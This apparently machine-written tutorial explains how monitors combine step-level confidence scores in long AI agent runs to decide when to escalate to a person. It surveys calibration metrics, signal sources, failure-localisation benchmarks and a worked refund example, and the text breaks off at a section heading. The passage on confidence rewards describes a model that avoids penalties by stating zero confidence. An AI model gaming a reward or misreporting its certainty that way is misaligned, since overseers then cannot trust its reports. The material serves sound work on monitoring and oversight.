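# Combining step-by-step uncertainty in long AI agent runs to decide when to escalate

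## What the monitor estimates, and the signals it works from

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, to carry out a task on its own. It works in a loop: the model proposes an action, software executes it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model proposes the next action. Each action and its result make up a *step*. One complete attempt at a task is a *run*, which research papers usually call a trajectory. A run may take dozens of steps, and because each step builds on the ones before it, one early mistake can ruin the rest.

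*Escalation* means stopping the agent's independent work and passing a question, an approval or the whole task to a person or a stronger model. People are slow and expensive, so an agent that escalates everything is of little use. A *monitor* is a program that follows the run and estimates how likely the run is to succeed, so that the agent escalates only the doubtful ones. The monitor can use only the *prefix*, the part of the run that has happened so far.

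Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer asks for a refund on "the headphones", but the order contains two pairs, one at 40 dollars and one at 90. The agent takes ten steps, and each gets a *step confidence*, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely that step is to be right. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Action | Step confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the customer's account | 0.99 |
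| 2 | Find the order | 0.97 |
| 3 | Check that the return period is still open | 0.95 |
| 4 | Decide which pair of headphones the customer means | 0.60 |
| 5 | Look up the price of that pair | 0.96 |
| 6 | Check how the customer paid | 0.98 |
| 7 | Prepare the refund | 0.97 |
| 8 | Send the money | 0.96 |
| 9 | Update the order record | 0.98 |
| 10 | Write to the customer | 0.99 |

The run's score depends on how the monitor combines the ten step confidences. Their product is 0.47, the lowest is 0.60, the mean is 0.94, and the last is 0.99. A team that escalates any score below 0.7 would stop the run under the first two rules and let it finish under the other two. The timing differs as well. Just before step 8, the last point at which the run can be stopped without loss, the product is 0.50, the lowest confidence is 0.60, the mean is 0.92, and the latest is 0.97. A monitor that looks only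 at the latest step would have raised the alarm at step 4 and dropped it at step 5.

### The probability of final success

The shop wants to know the *success estimate*, which is the probability that the whole run will succeed, given the prefix. This can differ greatly from the probability that the current step is right. At step 10, for example, the agent writes a polite and accurate message about the refund it has just made. That step is almost certainly fine, but the customer may still have received the wrong amount.

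*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available at the time. That information might be only the task description, a partial run or the finished work, and the estimate should change as more information becomes available.

A more general formulation comes from Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. They treat a run as a random process with three ingredients: actions A, observations O (whatever comes back from a tool or a user) and an environment state E. The state has two parts. One is the log of the interaction, which the agent can read in full. The other is the state of the underlying system, such as the shop's database, which the agent sees only through its tools. At each step i:

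Aᵢ ~ P( · | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁),  Oᵢ ~ P( · | Aᵢ, Eᵢ),  Eᵢ = h(Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ)

So the agent draws its action from a distribution that depends on the state and the last observation, the world draws a response, and a fixed rule h updates the state. If U is entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, the uncertainty of the whole run splits into a sum:

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ]

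The first term is the uncertainty in the task and the opening request, and the bracket contains the uncertainty in the agent's choice and in the observation it gets back. Most step scores cover only the agent's choice. Oh and colleagues point out that most existing methods omit the first term, but the trouble in the refund run began there, with an opening request that did not identify the headphones. The observation term is also hard to estimate. When they had the agent's model score a simulated user's messages, its scores differed markedly from those of the model that had produced the messages.

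Their formulation also requires average uncertainty to be lower for runs that earn a higher reward than for runs that earn a lower one. A score can meet this requirement without being a probability, but a business weighing ten minutes of a reviewer's time against a 50-dollar error needs a probability of error to multiply by the 50 dollars.

The entropy sum also doesn't convert neatly into a chance of success. The refund agent could check the payment method before or after the price, and a model that wavers between these two workable orders adds entropy without adding risk. Oh and colleagues list as an open problem that nobody can tell from a high score at a step whether the model doesn't know the right action or whether several actions are right. They also criticize the usual ways of adding up step scores for ignoring what an agent learns during the run. For example, an agent that asks the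 customer "which pair?" removes uncertainty that would otherwise affect step 4 and everything after it.

### What counts as a right step

A step confidence is the probability that a step is right, so it depends on how "right" is defined. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between counting a step as right if it met its local goal and counting it as right if the task can still succeed after it.

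Suppose the customer meant the 90-dollar pair and the agent chose the 40-dollar one. Under the local-goal convention, step 4 is wrong and steps 5 to 10 are right, because each of them properly does what it set out to do. Under the other convention, steps 4 to 7 are all right, because the agent could still notice the ambiguity and go back. Step 8 sends the money. If the shop cannot correct a payment once it has gone out, step 8 and every step after it are wrong. In that case, the *first error*, meaning the earliest step labelled wrong, is step 4 or step 8 depending on the convention.

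Lin and colleagues describe the choice between the two conventions as a trade-off between labels that people can observe and labels that combine cleanly. With "can still succeed" labels, a run by definition succeeds exactly when all its steps are right. Local labels require assuming this, and the assumption fails whenever an agent repairs its own mistake. However, a reviewer can usually check a local goal by looking at the step, while nobody can directly observe whether a successful continuation exists. One can estimate this by restarting the agent many times from the same prefix and counting how often it succeeds, but that count is already an estimate of final success, which the monitor was supposed to provide.

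Published step accuracies depend heavily on how a step is judged correct. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored an agent built on GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. When a step had to match the click and operation in the recording, 19.4% of steps were correct. When a language model judged the steps and accepted harmless exploration and alternative routes, 31.7% were correct. The two sets of labels disagreed on about a quarter of all steps. On the live version of the benchmark, 13.7% of steps were correct when only those that reached a required page counted, and roughly twice as many were correct when the steps leading up to that page also counted. Labelled data is also scarce. Of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, four had a label for every turn.

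### Calibration and ranking

An estimate is *calibrated* if a share p of the cases given probability p succeed. For example, three monitors might score the same 20 refund runs, of which 14 succeed. Monitor A gives 0.7 to every run. Monitor B gives 0.9 to ten runs, of which nine succeed, and 0.5 to the other ten, of which five succeed. Monitor C uses the same two groups as B but gives them 0.99 and 0.95.

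| Monitor | Scores | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.99 or 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst groups predictions of similar size, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For C, the gaps are 0.09 and 0.45, which average to 0.27. The result depends somewhat on how the analyst chooses the groups.

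AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The treatment of ties matters when a score can take only a few values. The 14 successes and 6 failures here form 14 × 6 = 84 pairs. Monitor B scores the success higher in 45 pairs, ties in 34 and scores the failure higher in 5, so its AUROC is (45 + 17) / 84 = 0.74. C has the same AUROC because it orders the runs the same way. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, warns that if every run in a sample succeeds, AUROC is undefined rather than perfect, because there are no pairs to compare.

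The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a constant set by the overall success rate. For A that is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and for B it is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17. C has the same credit as B, but its inflated predictions add a penalty more than twice as large, so it scores worse than A, which uses no information from the run.

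Monitor A is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation, because it gives no reason to send one run to a reviewer rather than another. A similar problem occurs in practice. When Kaddour and colleagues asked a model to review finished code, its estimates were badly inflated (ECE 0.42) and barely ranked good work above bad (AUROC 0.58). Platt scaling, which fits a smooth, rising curve from scores to observed success rates, brought the ECE down to 0.01. The ranking stayed as poor as before, because a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order. Calibration is easy to fix if labelled runs are available, but improving the ranking requires a better signal.

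### Where the step scores come from

There are five main sources. They differ in the access they need to the model and in the extra calls they make to it.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra model calls in a ten-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None |
| Agreement among resampled actions | Text only | 30 with three extra samples per step |
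| Separate critic | Text only | 10 |
| Behavioural signs | The log of the run | None |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Zeng and colleagues turn these *token probabilities* into a step confidence in two ways. The first is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the action, which equals the inverse of perplexity. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.73. The second uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability across possible tokens at each position. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, also track the least likely token, which an average can hide.

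All of these measure how predictable the wording was, so a wrong click can score well if its wording was predictable, and a right one can score badly if the model could have phrased it in two ways. With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, Zeng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.34 for perplexity under the strict labels, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because wrong steps tended to get higher scores than right ones. When they set aside the half of the steps with the lowest scores, the share of right steps among the remainder fell from 19.4% to 12.4%. On AMEX, a benchmark of phone-screen tasks, the same signal reached 0.68 to 0.75. Without testing it on its own tasks, a team cannot be sure whether a higher score means a step is more or less likely to be right. Many closed models also do not provide token probabilities, and in the live web tests GPT-5.4's interface returned none on 1,289 of 2,819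 calls, although every call had requested them.

*Stated confidence* is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. Li and colleagues had their agents write a number from 0 to 100 at every step, in the same response as the action. This works with any model and adds a few tokens. The numbers tend to be high and round, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the numbers shift with what the other party seems to want to hear. The prompt also has to specify which probability the model should give. "How sure are you of this step?" and "How likely is this task to succeed?" should get different answers at step 10 of the refund run.

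To measure *agreement*, the monitor asks the model for the same decision several times, rather than asking it to introspect, and takes the share of answers that match the proposed action. If the refund agent picks the 40-dollar pair in three samples out of five, the step scores 0.60. Sethi tested a version that rewords the prompt three times, so the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. On a small model, this version ranked answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but used 4.32 times as many calls as a single answer. It also replaced low-scoring answers with fresh samples, which changed no outcomes.

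Another signal is how much whole runs of the same task differ. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. Accuracy was 82–87% when the ten runs followed at most two distinct paths and 41–65% when they followed four or more. Using this variation to detect failures gave an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. It is of little help to a live monitor, though, because the other runs must finish first and repeating a task can repeat real actions, such as issuing a refund.

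Agreement between samples is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it always assumes that a customer means the cheaper pair, all five of five samples will agree on a guess. Sethi cites a 2026 audit by Ding that found agreement to be weakest as a signal for overconfident frontier models. Comparing the text of two actions also can't reliably show whether they match. Two differently worded database queries can return the same rows, and, as Lin and colleagues note, two identical calls can return different results if the environment has changed in between.

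A *separate critic* is a second model call that reads the task, the history and the proposed action and returns a score. In one variant, the critic answers "true" or "false" to whether the action is correct, and the monitor uses the probability of "true" as the score, so it again needs access to token probabilities. A critic is not judging its own choice, but it still tends to overestimate success. Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically span several files, and had a second agent built on the same model review each result. The reviewers predicted a 77% success rate for Gemini 3 Pro, but the actual rate was 22%. The predicted and actual rates were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

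For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any work began, an assessor put the chance of success at 45% and said the main risk was that the agent would not know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing the finished code, which looked plausible, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs first helped somewhat. It reduced the share of failed work that they gave at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

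*Behavioural signs* can be detected without a model's assessment. Zeng and colleagues flag an action that begins in the same way as one of the previous three, which catches short loops. Li and colleagues search the agent's text for phrases that signal a change of direction. Their matches were almost never wrong, but the search missed about a quarter of the changes that human annotators had marked. A monitor can also compare what the agent reports with what the tool returned, and so catch a message that promises 90 dollars after a payment of 40. These checks take little compute, and their alarms are easy to explain to a reviewer. But the signs are ambiguous, since a repeated call may be a sensible retry after a timeout and a change of direction may be a correction. The checks also find nothing at step 4, because the agent chose a real item and the database returned a real price.

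### Search raises confidence, running code lowers it

Tool results affect several of these signals, especially stated confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of tool in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. *Evidence tools*, such as web search, bring in outside information that may be noisy or irrelevant. *Verification tools*, such as a code interpreter, run something and return definite results, including error messages.

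The pilot study used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings: without tools, with tools and instructions for using them, and with tools after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on their use. The tools were search, tested on two sets of factual questions, and a code interpreter, tested on three sets of mathematics problems. The study measured the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings, so that gains in accuracy could not distort the comparison.

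| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by instruction | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose at each stage when the model used search, but fell when it used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often crashes, which signals that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and the model treats getting results as support for its answer.

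The explanation is plausible, but the two tools were tested on different questions, so the design cannot separate the effect of the tool from the difference between trivia and mathematics. Instruction alone also made the model worse at mathematics (on AIME 2024 accuracy dropped from 12.2% to 4.4%), and some of the lost confidence there may reflect trouble with the tool. The level of confidence matters as much as whether a tool raised or lowered it. Even in the lowest cell of the table, HotpotQA without a tool, the model was on average 86% sure of answers that were wrong. Most of the early steps in the refund run are look-ups, which use evidence tools, and finding an order record does not show that the record settles which headphones the customer meant.

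Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward for honest confidence as well as for correct answers. One reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Under this rule, an answer stated with zero confidence scores 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid a penalty for wrong answers by stating zero confidence. On Natural Questions the 3B model did something like this: its ECE fell to 0.09, but its accuracy was 22%, compared with 43% under ordinary training. A second reward gave every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. This kept accuracy at 45.5%, cut the ECE from 0.53 to 0.30, and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70. All the models in the study were small by current standards, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and all the tasks had short answers that a program can check. It is not yet known how far the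 pattern holds for large models on long tasks.

### A critic that remembers its mistakes

Anyone who rents a closed model can't train it. The Critic Experience Bank of Zeng and colleagues works without changing the model, by giving the critic a memory. Before each action, the critic states a confidence score. After the run, a language model rereads it with hindsight and labels every step productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and each step gets the majority label. The bank stores each step's task, situation, action and feedback, along with the hindsight label and the critic's original score. For each new action, a simple word-matching search retrieves the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones, which are added to the critic's prompt. The prompt can then show, for example, that the critic gave 0.9 to a similar step that turned out to be unproductive.

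The tests covered Mind2Web (1,009 recorded runs), its live version (232 tasks), AMEX (1,000 episodes) and 200 command-line tasks, each with three models as critic. Under the strict labels, the bank had the best or joint best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of test set and critic. The next table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web. Its last row, calculated from the share of correct steps, shows a predictor that gives every step the same score, as monitor A does.

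| Signal | Strict labels: ECE / Brier / AUROC | Permissive labels: ECE / Brier / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 / 0.69 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.60 / 0.32 |
| Stated confidence | 0.50 / 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.55 |
| Critic, probability of "true" | 0.40 / 0.39 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.32 / 0.70 |
| Critic that reasons first | 0.46 / 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.32 / 0.69 |
| Critic with experience bank | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.16 / 0.84 |
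| Same score for every step | 0 / 0.16 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.22 / 0.50 |

Under the strict labels, the constant has a better Brier score than every signal, including the bank. The constant is only a yardstick, because nobody in deployment knows the share of right steps in advance, but it puts the bank's large improvement in ECE in perspective. Much of that improvement comes from lowering wildly inflated scores towards a low base rate. Removing the bank from the critic supports this reading, since ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.32 while AUROC fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. Under the permissive labels, which are arguably closer to what a shop would mean by a useful step, the critic with the bank clearly beats the constant.

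Leaving the unproductive examples out of the prompt raised ECE to 0.24, more than drawing examples at random did. On Mind2Web, the hindsight labels delivered 95% of the improvement that a bank with correct labels would have brought; on AMEX, they delivered 61%. Hindsight labels can miss mistakes that come to light only after the run ends. If the refund agent refunds the wrong pair and the run ends before the customer complains, the log contains no sign of the mistake, and step 4 is likely to enter the bank as productive.

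Zeng and colleagues also simulated how much better step scores would help a reviewer. In the simulation, a perfect reviewer corrects the three lowest-scoring steps of each Mind2Web run, and the run succeeds if every step is then right. Without review, 2.1% of runs succeed. Choosing steps by the bank's scores raises this to 23.7%, compared with 22.8% for stated confidence and 20.7% for perplexity, which ranked worse than chance across the pooled steps. Choosing only steps that are actually wrong would give 34.9%. The simulation keeps the rest of the run fixed after each correction, whereas in a real run the later steps would change.

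## Find where runs go wrong

The right way to combine step scores depends on how an agent's runs tend to fail. In the refund run, one doubtful choice at step 4 sits among nine confident steps, and the lowest score, 0.60, reveals it. If the agent were instead a little careless throughout and all ten steps scored 0.93, the product would be 0.48, almost the same as before, but a rule that flags individual low scores would miss the problem. If the agent got stuck and looked up the same order twenty times, scoring 0.97 each time, no single step would look doubtful, and the product would fall to 0.54 only because there were twenty steps.

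| How the run fails | Typical step scores | What reveals the failure |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive mistake | One low score among high ones | The lowest score |
| Slow drift | Many scores slightly below normal | The product, or another running total |
| Looping | Normal scores for repeated actions | A count of repeated actions |
| Running out of steps | Normal scores, little progress | Steps used, compared with the limit |

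The position of the mistake also matters because it determines how long a monitor has to react. In the refund run, the monitor has from step 4 until the money leaves at step 8.

### First errors in ALFWorld

Lin and colleagues located the first errors in agent runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They ran two small open models several times on each of 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps per run. The simulator's hand-written planner can work out how many steps remain to the goal from any position. A step counted as right if it did not increase that number. The agent also stated its confidence in each action.

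| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Average length in steps | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 201 | 258 |
| Position of the first error, as a share of the run | 35% | 20% |
| Stated confidence at that step | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Share of runs with an error that got back to where they were | 60% | 63% |
| Share of runs with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

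Llama has fewer runs because the planner sometimes took more than two minutes, and the researchers then abandoned the whole batch.

Both models were confident when they made their first mistake, and Llama was about as confident then as on a typical step. About 96% of its steps were right, and its average step confidence was 0.11 to 0.13 below that rate, or about 0.84. A rule that flags the lowest score would have had little basis for picking out the first mistake.

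Most of the runs with an error recovered, but few succeeded. A run counted as recovered once its remaining plan was back to its length before the error. Suppose an agent is 12 steps from the goal, makes a mistake that leaves it 18 steps away, and needs 10 more steps to get back to 12. It has recovered, but it has used 11 steps and is no closer to the goal. Lin and colleagues conclude that these runs fail because they use up their budget undoing the damage. When the first error came early, only 3% of Qwen's runs and 6% of Llama's succeeded.

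Task difficulty may explain part of this. Qwen finished the easiest type of chore in 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time. The hardest type took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. Hard chores give an agent more chances to err and fewer spare steps, so an error may partly reflect the difficulty of the chore. Running the same games with a higher step limit would show how much of the loss comes from the limit.

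The published rates imply that about 68 of Qwen's 249 failed runs and 46 of Llama's 284 contained no wrong step. A step that changes nothing counts as right, so an agent can open the same drawer until it reaches the step limit without making an error. Multiplying the step scores together would give such a run a score of 1, even if every score were accurate, so a monitor needs the step count to catch it.

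### What annotators mark in failed runs

Most tasks come without a planner, so people have to read the logs to find where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and set the usual definition of a *decisive* mistake. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the rest of the run proceed correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

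Three larger collections followed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled runs on command-line tasks by seven models in three agent frameworks. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) labelled customer-service runs for an airline and a shop, and a smaller set of coding runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered coding, web tasks, travel planning and services. Where available, the table gives agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

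| Labels by | Failed runs | Agreement on the step | Where the decisive mistake fell | Best exact location by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 | Experts unsure of 15–30% of labels at first | – | 14% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | Kappa at least 0.94 | Median step 7 of 27 | – |
| Qi and colleagues, service | 400 | Kappa 0.91 | Middle to late | 53% |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 86 | Kappa 0.67 | Middle to late | 24% |
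| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 1,140 | Same step in 40% of pairs | Median 48 steps before the end | 24% |

The highest agreement comes from studies in which annotators started from shared drafts. For the command-line runs, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels and two people checked them. That study also used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Qi and colleagues showed their annotators suggestions from three models and excluded the 24 of 110 coding runs on which no two annotators agreed. Zhang, Feng and colleagues provided only a factual summary of each run, and in 38% of pairs, their annotators chose steps more than 20 apart. Their runs were also long, with a median of 145 steps, so the lack of drafts cannot explain the whole gap. Still, a team that labels long runs from scratch should expect agreement closer to the lower figure.

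Models have become better at finding the decisive step, mainly in short runs. Qi and colleagues measured that Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 47% of runs on the part of Who&When where runs average nine steps, and in 28% on the part where they average 52. In a 200-run sample of LongRCA Bench, the best method found it in 30% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. All these methods read the complete run after it has failed, which a live monitor cannot do.

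Two well-known collections, MAST and TRAIL, serve other purposes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe MAST as a catalogue of recurring kinds of failure, and TRAIL as labelling stretches of a log with error types and their impact.

Researchers can also get labels easily by inserting the mistakes themselves. Who&When Pro was built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). These labels can reward a model for spotting odd text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) trained a simple word-based classifier to judge each step's reasoning without seeing any other step. The classifier found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems.

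On AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural failures, a similar classifier located 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The benchmark's makers also chose where to insert each error, so those positions aren't evidence of where agents fail on their own. A team that wants to know how its own agent fails needs examples of natural failures.

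### Early and late origins

Whether failures start early or late depends partly on what counts as the start. Zhao and colleagues marked three points in failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive mistake came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never got back on course at step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at step 16.

In one of these runs, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent was committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the project. In the refund run, the agent would make the mistake at step 4 and be committed to it by step 8, and the first sign of it would appear when the customer complains.

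ALFWorld's first errors add another definition. They include mistakes that the agent later repaired, so they tend to come earlier than decisive ones.

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Qi and colleagues also labelled the earliest decisive mistake, but they often found it in the middle or late part of the run. They explain that the agents gather information first and make the important decisions afterwards. In a 49-step airline run, for example, a customer asked to upgrade only the outbound flight. At step 25 the agent offered to do so, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin class for every flight in a reservation. Several payments then failed, and the run ended with a transfer to a human. The refund run follows the same pattern, with three look-ups before the important decision.

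In LongRCA Bench, the timing of the decisive mistake varies widely by task, even though the definition stays the same. Across the benchmark's five sources, the median distance from the mistake to the end of the run ranges from 24 to 186 steps. No source has a median run length above 258 steps, so in at least one of them the mistake probably tends to fall in the first third of the run. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that the first errors of failed runs cluster near both the beginning and the end.

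Stronger models also seem to fail later. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model failed to find the right file in more than half of its failed runs. A 550-billion-parameter version reached the right lines in most of its failed runs but got the fix wrong. In the ALFWorld results, the weaker model also made its first error earlier. A team that changes its model should therefore label a new set of failures.

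Agents often carry on long after a run has become hopeless, which makes the mistake look early as a share of the run. Automatic labelling has the opposite effect and makes mistakes look late. The diagnostic tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) located 54–57% of the errors that occurred in the middle of coding runs but only 19–26% of those in the first fifth. When the initial plan is flawed, the run never visibly changes from right to wrong, so the tool often picked a later step at which the consequences appeared.

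### How long a mistake stays repairable

In the command-line runs, the median gap between the decisive mistake and the point of no return was one step. (This differs from the gap between their median positions, which was five steps.) There was no gap in 39% of runs, and in 20% it was longer than ten steps. "No return" here means that the agent never recovered, but a person might still have been able to rescue the run.

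Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor could use that gap. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the lost runs when it was given just the name of the task, and 29% when it was also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return. The improvement with added requirements suggests giving the refund agent's monitor the customer's request and the shop's refund policy as well as the log.

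The causes of these mistakes help explain why step scores miss them. In 58% of the failed command-line runs, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored or misread it. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption, as the refund agent does if it guesses which headphones the customer means. The agent may then be confident at every later step, because each one follows from the assumption.

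Most mistakes do not decide a run's outcome. Of the successful command-line runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every wrong step in 50 failed runs from earlier benchmarks. The annotators marked 381, nearly eight per run, but only one per run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports about 7.5 wrong steps per failed terminal run, but only 2.8 per run on software repositories.

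A monitor that escalated at every wrong step would therefore interrupt many runs that were going to succeed. How long a repair takes is also a useful clue. In the command-line runs, successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for failed attempts.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Wrong steps can cluster for several reasons. One wrong step can lead directly to others, as with the failed payments in the airline run. A hard task can also cause several wrong steps. And a language model may make more mistakes simply because its context contains its earlier ones, an effect known as *self-conditioning*.

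*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested for this with a task that needs no planning. At each turn, the model looks up values in a dictionary and adds them to a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the main results, which cover Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and errors in the history caused further errors regardless of model size. The effect disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering.

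Asking a model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only if the task does not depend on older information. The refund agent, for example, would still need the customer's original request, although software could remove failed attempts from its context.

These experiments do not show how strongly late-2026 models condition on their own errors in long runs with real tools. Most current agents reason before they act, which should weaken the effect. But reasoning does not prevent errors that follow from a false assumption, and those can make later steps fail together even in a model with no self-conditioning. Step errors in the ALFWorld runs were correlated, whereas a monitor that multiplies step confidences assumes they are independent.

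### Labelling your own failed runs

Annotators of LongRCA Bench typically needed 30 to 40 minutes to label each run, so two people labelling 50 runs each would need about 60 hours in total. The procedure below draws on the methods of these studies.

1. Collect natural failures from the agent and model in use, and set aside those caused only by infrastructure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes runs that failed solely because of a timeout in an outside service, for instance.
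2. Choose between the local-goal and "can still succeed" conventions, and write down what counts as a wrong step and as a decisive mistake, with an example of each.
3. Have two people read each run independently, without a model's suggestions. They should record the first wrong step, the decisive mistake, the last step at which someone could still have prevented the harm, and the first visible sign of trouble. Each label needs a reason that points to specific lines in the log.
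4. Ask annotators to mark the labels they are unsure of, then discuss those and any disagreements. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators finalized a label only when all of them agreed.
5. Where disagreement remains, keep all the plausible steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the run, because a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation.
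6. Label some successful runs in the same way, to learn which mistakes the agent usually repairs.
7. Count how many failures came from one decisive mistake, slow drift, looping or running out of steps, and how many steps usually remained in which to prevent the harm. Repeat the count after any change of model or tools.

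## Multiply the step confidences

The simplest way to estimate a run's chance of success is to multiply its step confidences. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used this rule in 2023 to score chains of mathematical reasoning, with a second model rating each line. Probability theory has an exact version of the rule, but it requires numbers that a monitor usually doesn't have.

### The exact rule

Assume for now that a run succeeds only if every step is right. The probability that the first two steps are both right is the probability that the first is right, times the probability that the second is right given that the first was. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. The *hazard* of a step, written λ, is the probability that it fails given that every earlier step succeeded. For a run of n steps, the probability of success R is then

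R = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

Lin and colleagues point out that this holds however much the steps influence one another, because each factor is already conditioned on the steps before it.

If every step has the same success rate p, the formula for n steps simplifies to pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* solves this for the number of steps at which the task's success rate falls to a level s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step, its success rate on the whole task falls below 50% at 69 steps. If it is right 99.9% of the time, that happens at 693 steps.

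Partway through a run, the product estimates only the chance that nothing has gone wrong so far. For the refund agent, it is 0.91 after step 3, 0.55 after step 4 and 0.50 after step 7. To get the success estimate, the monitor must also multiply by the remaining steps' success rates in past runs. If those rates are 0.96 for sending the money, 0.98 for updating the record and 0.99 for writing to the customer, their product is 0.93, and the success estimate before step 8 is 0.50 × 0.93 = 0.47.

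### What a monitor multiplies instead

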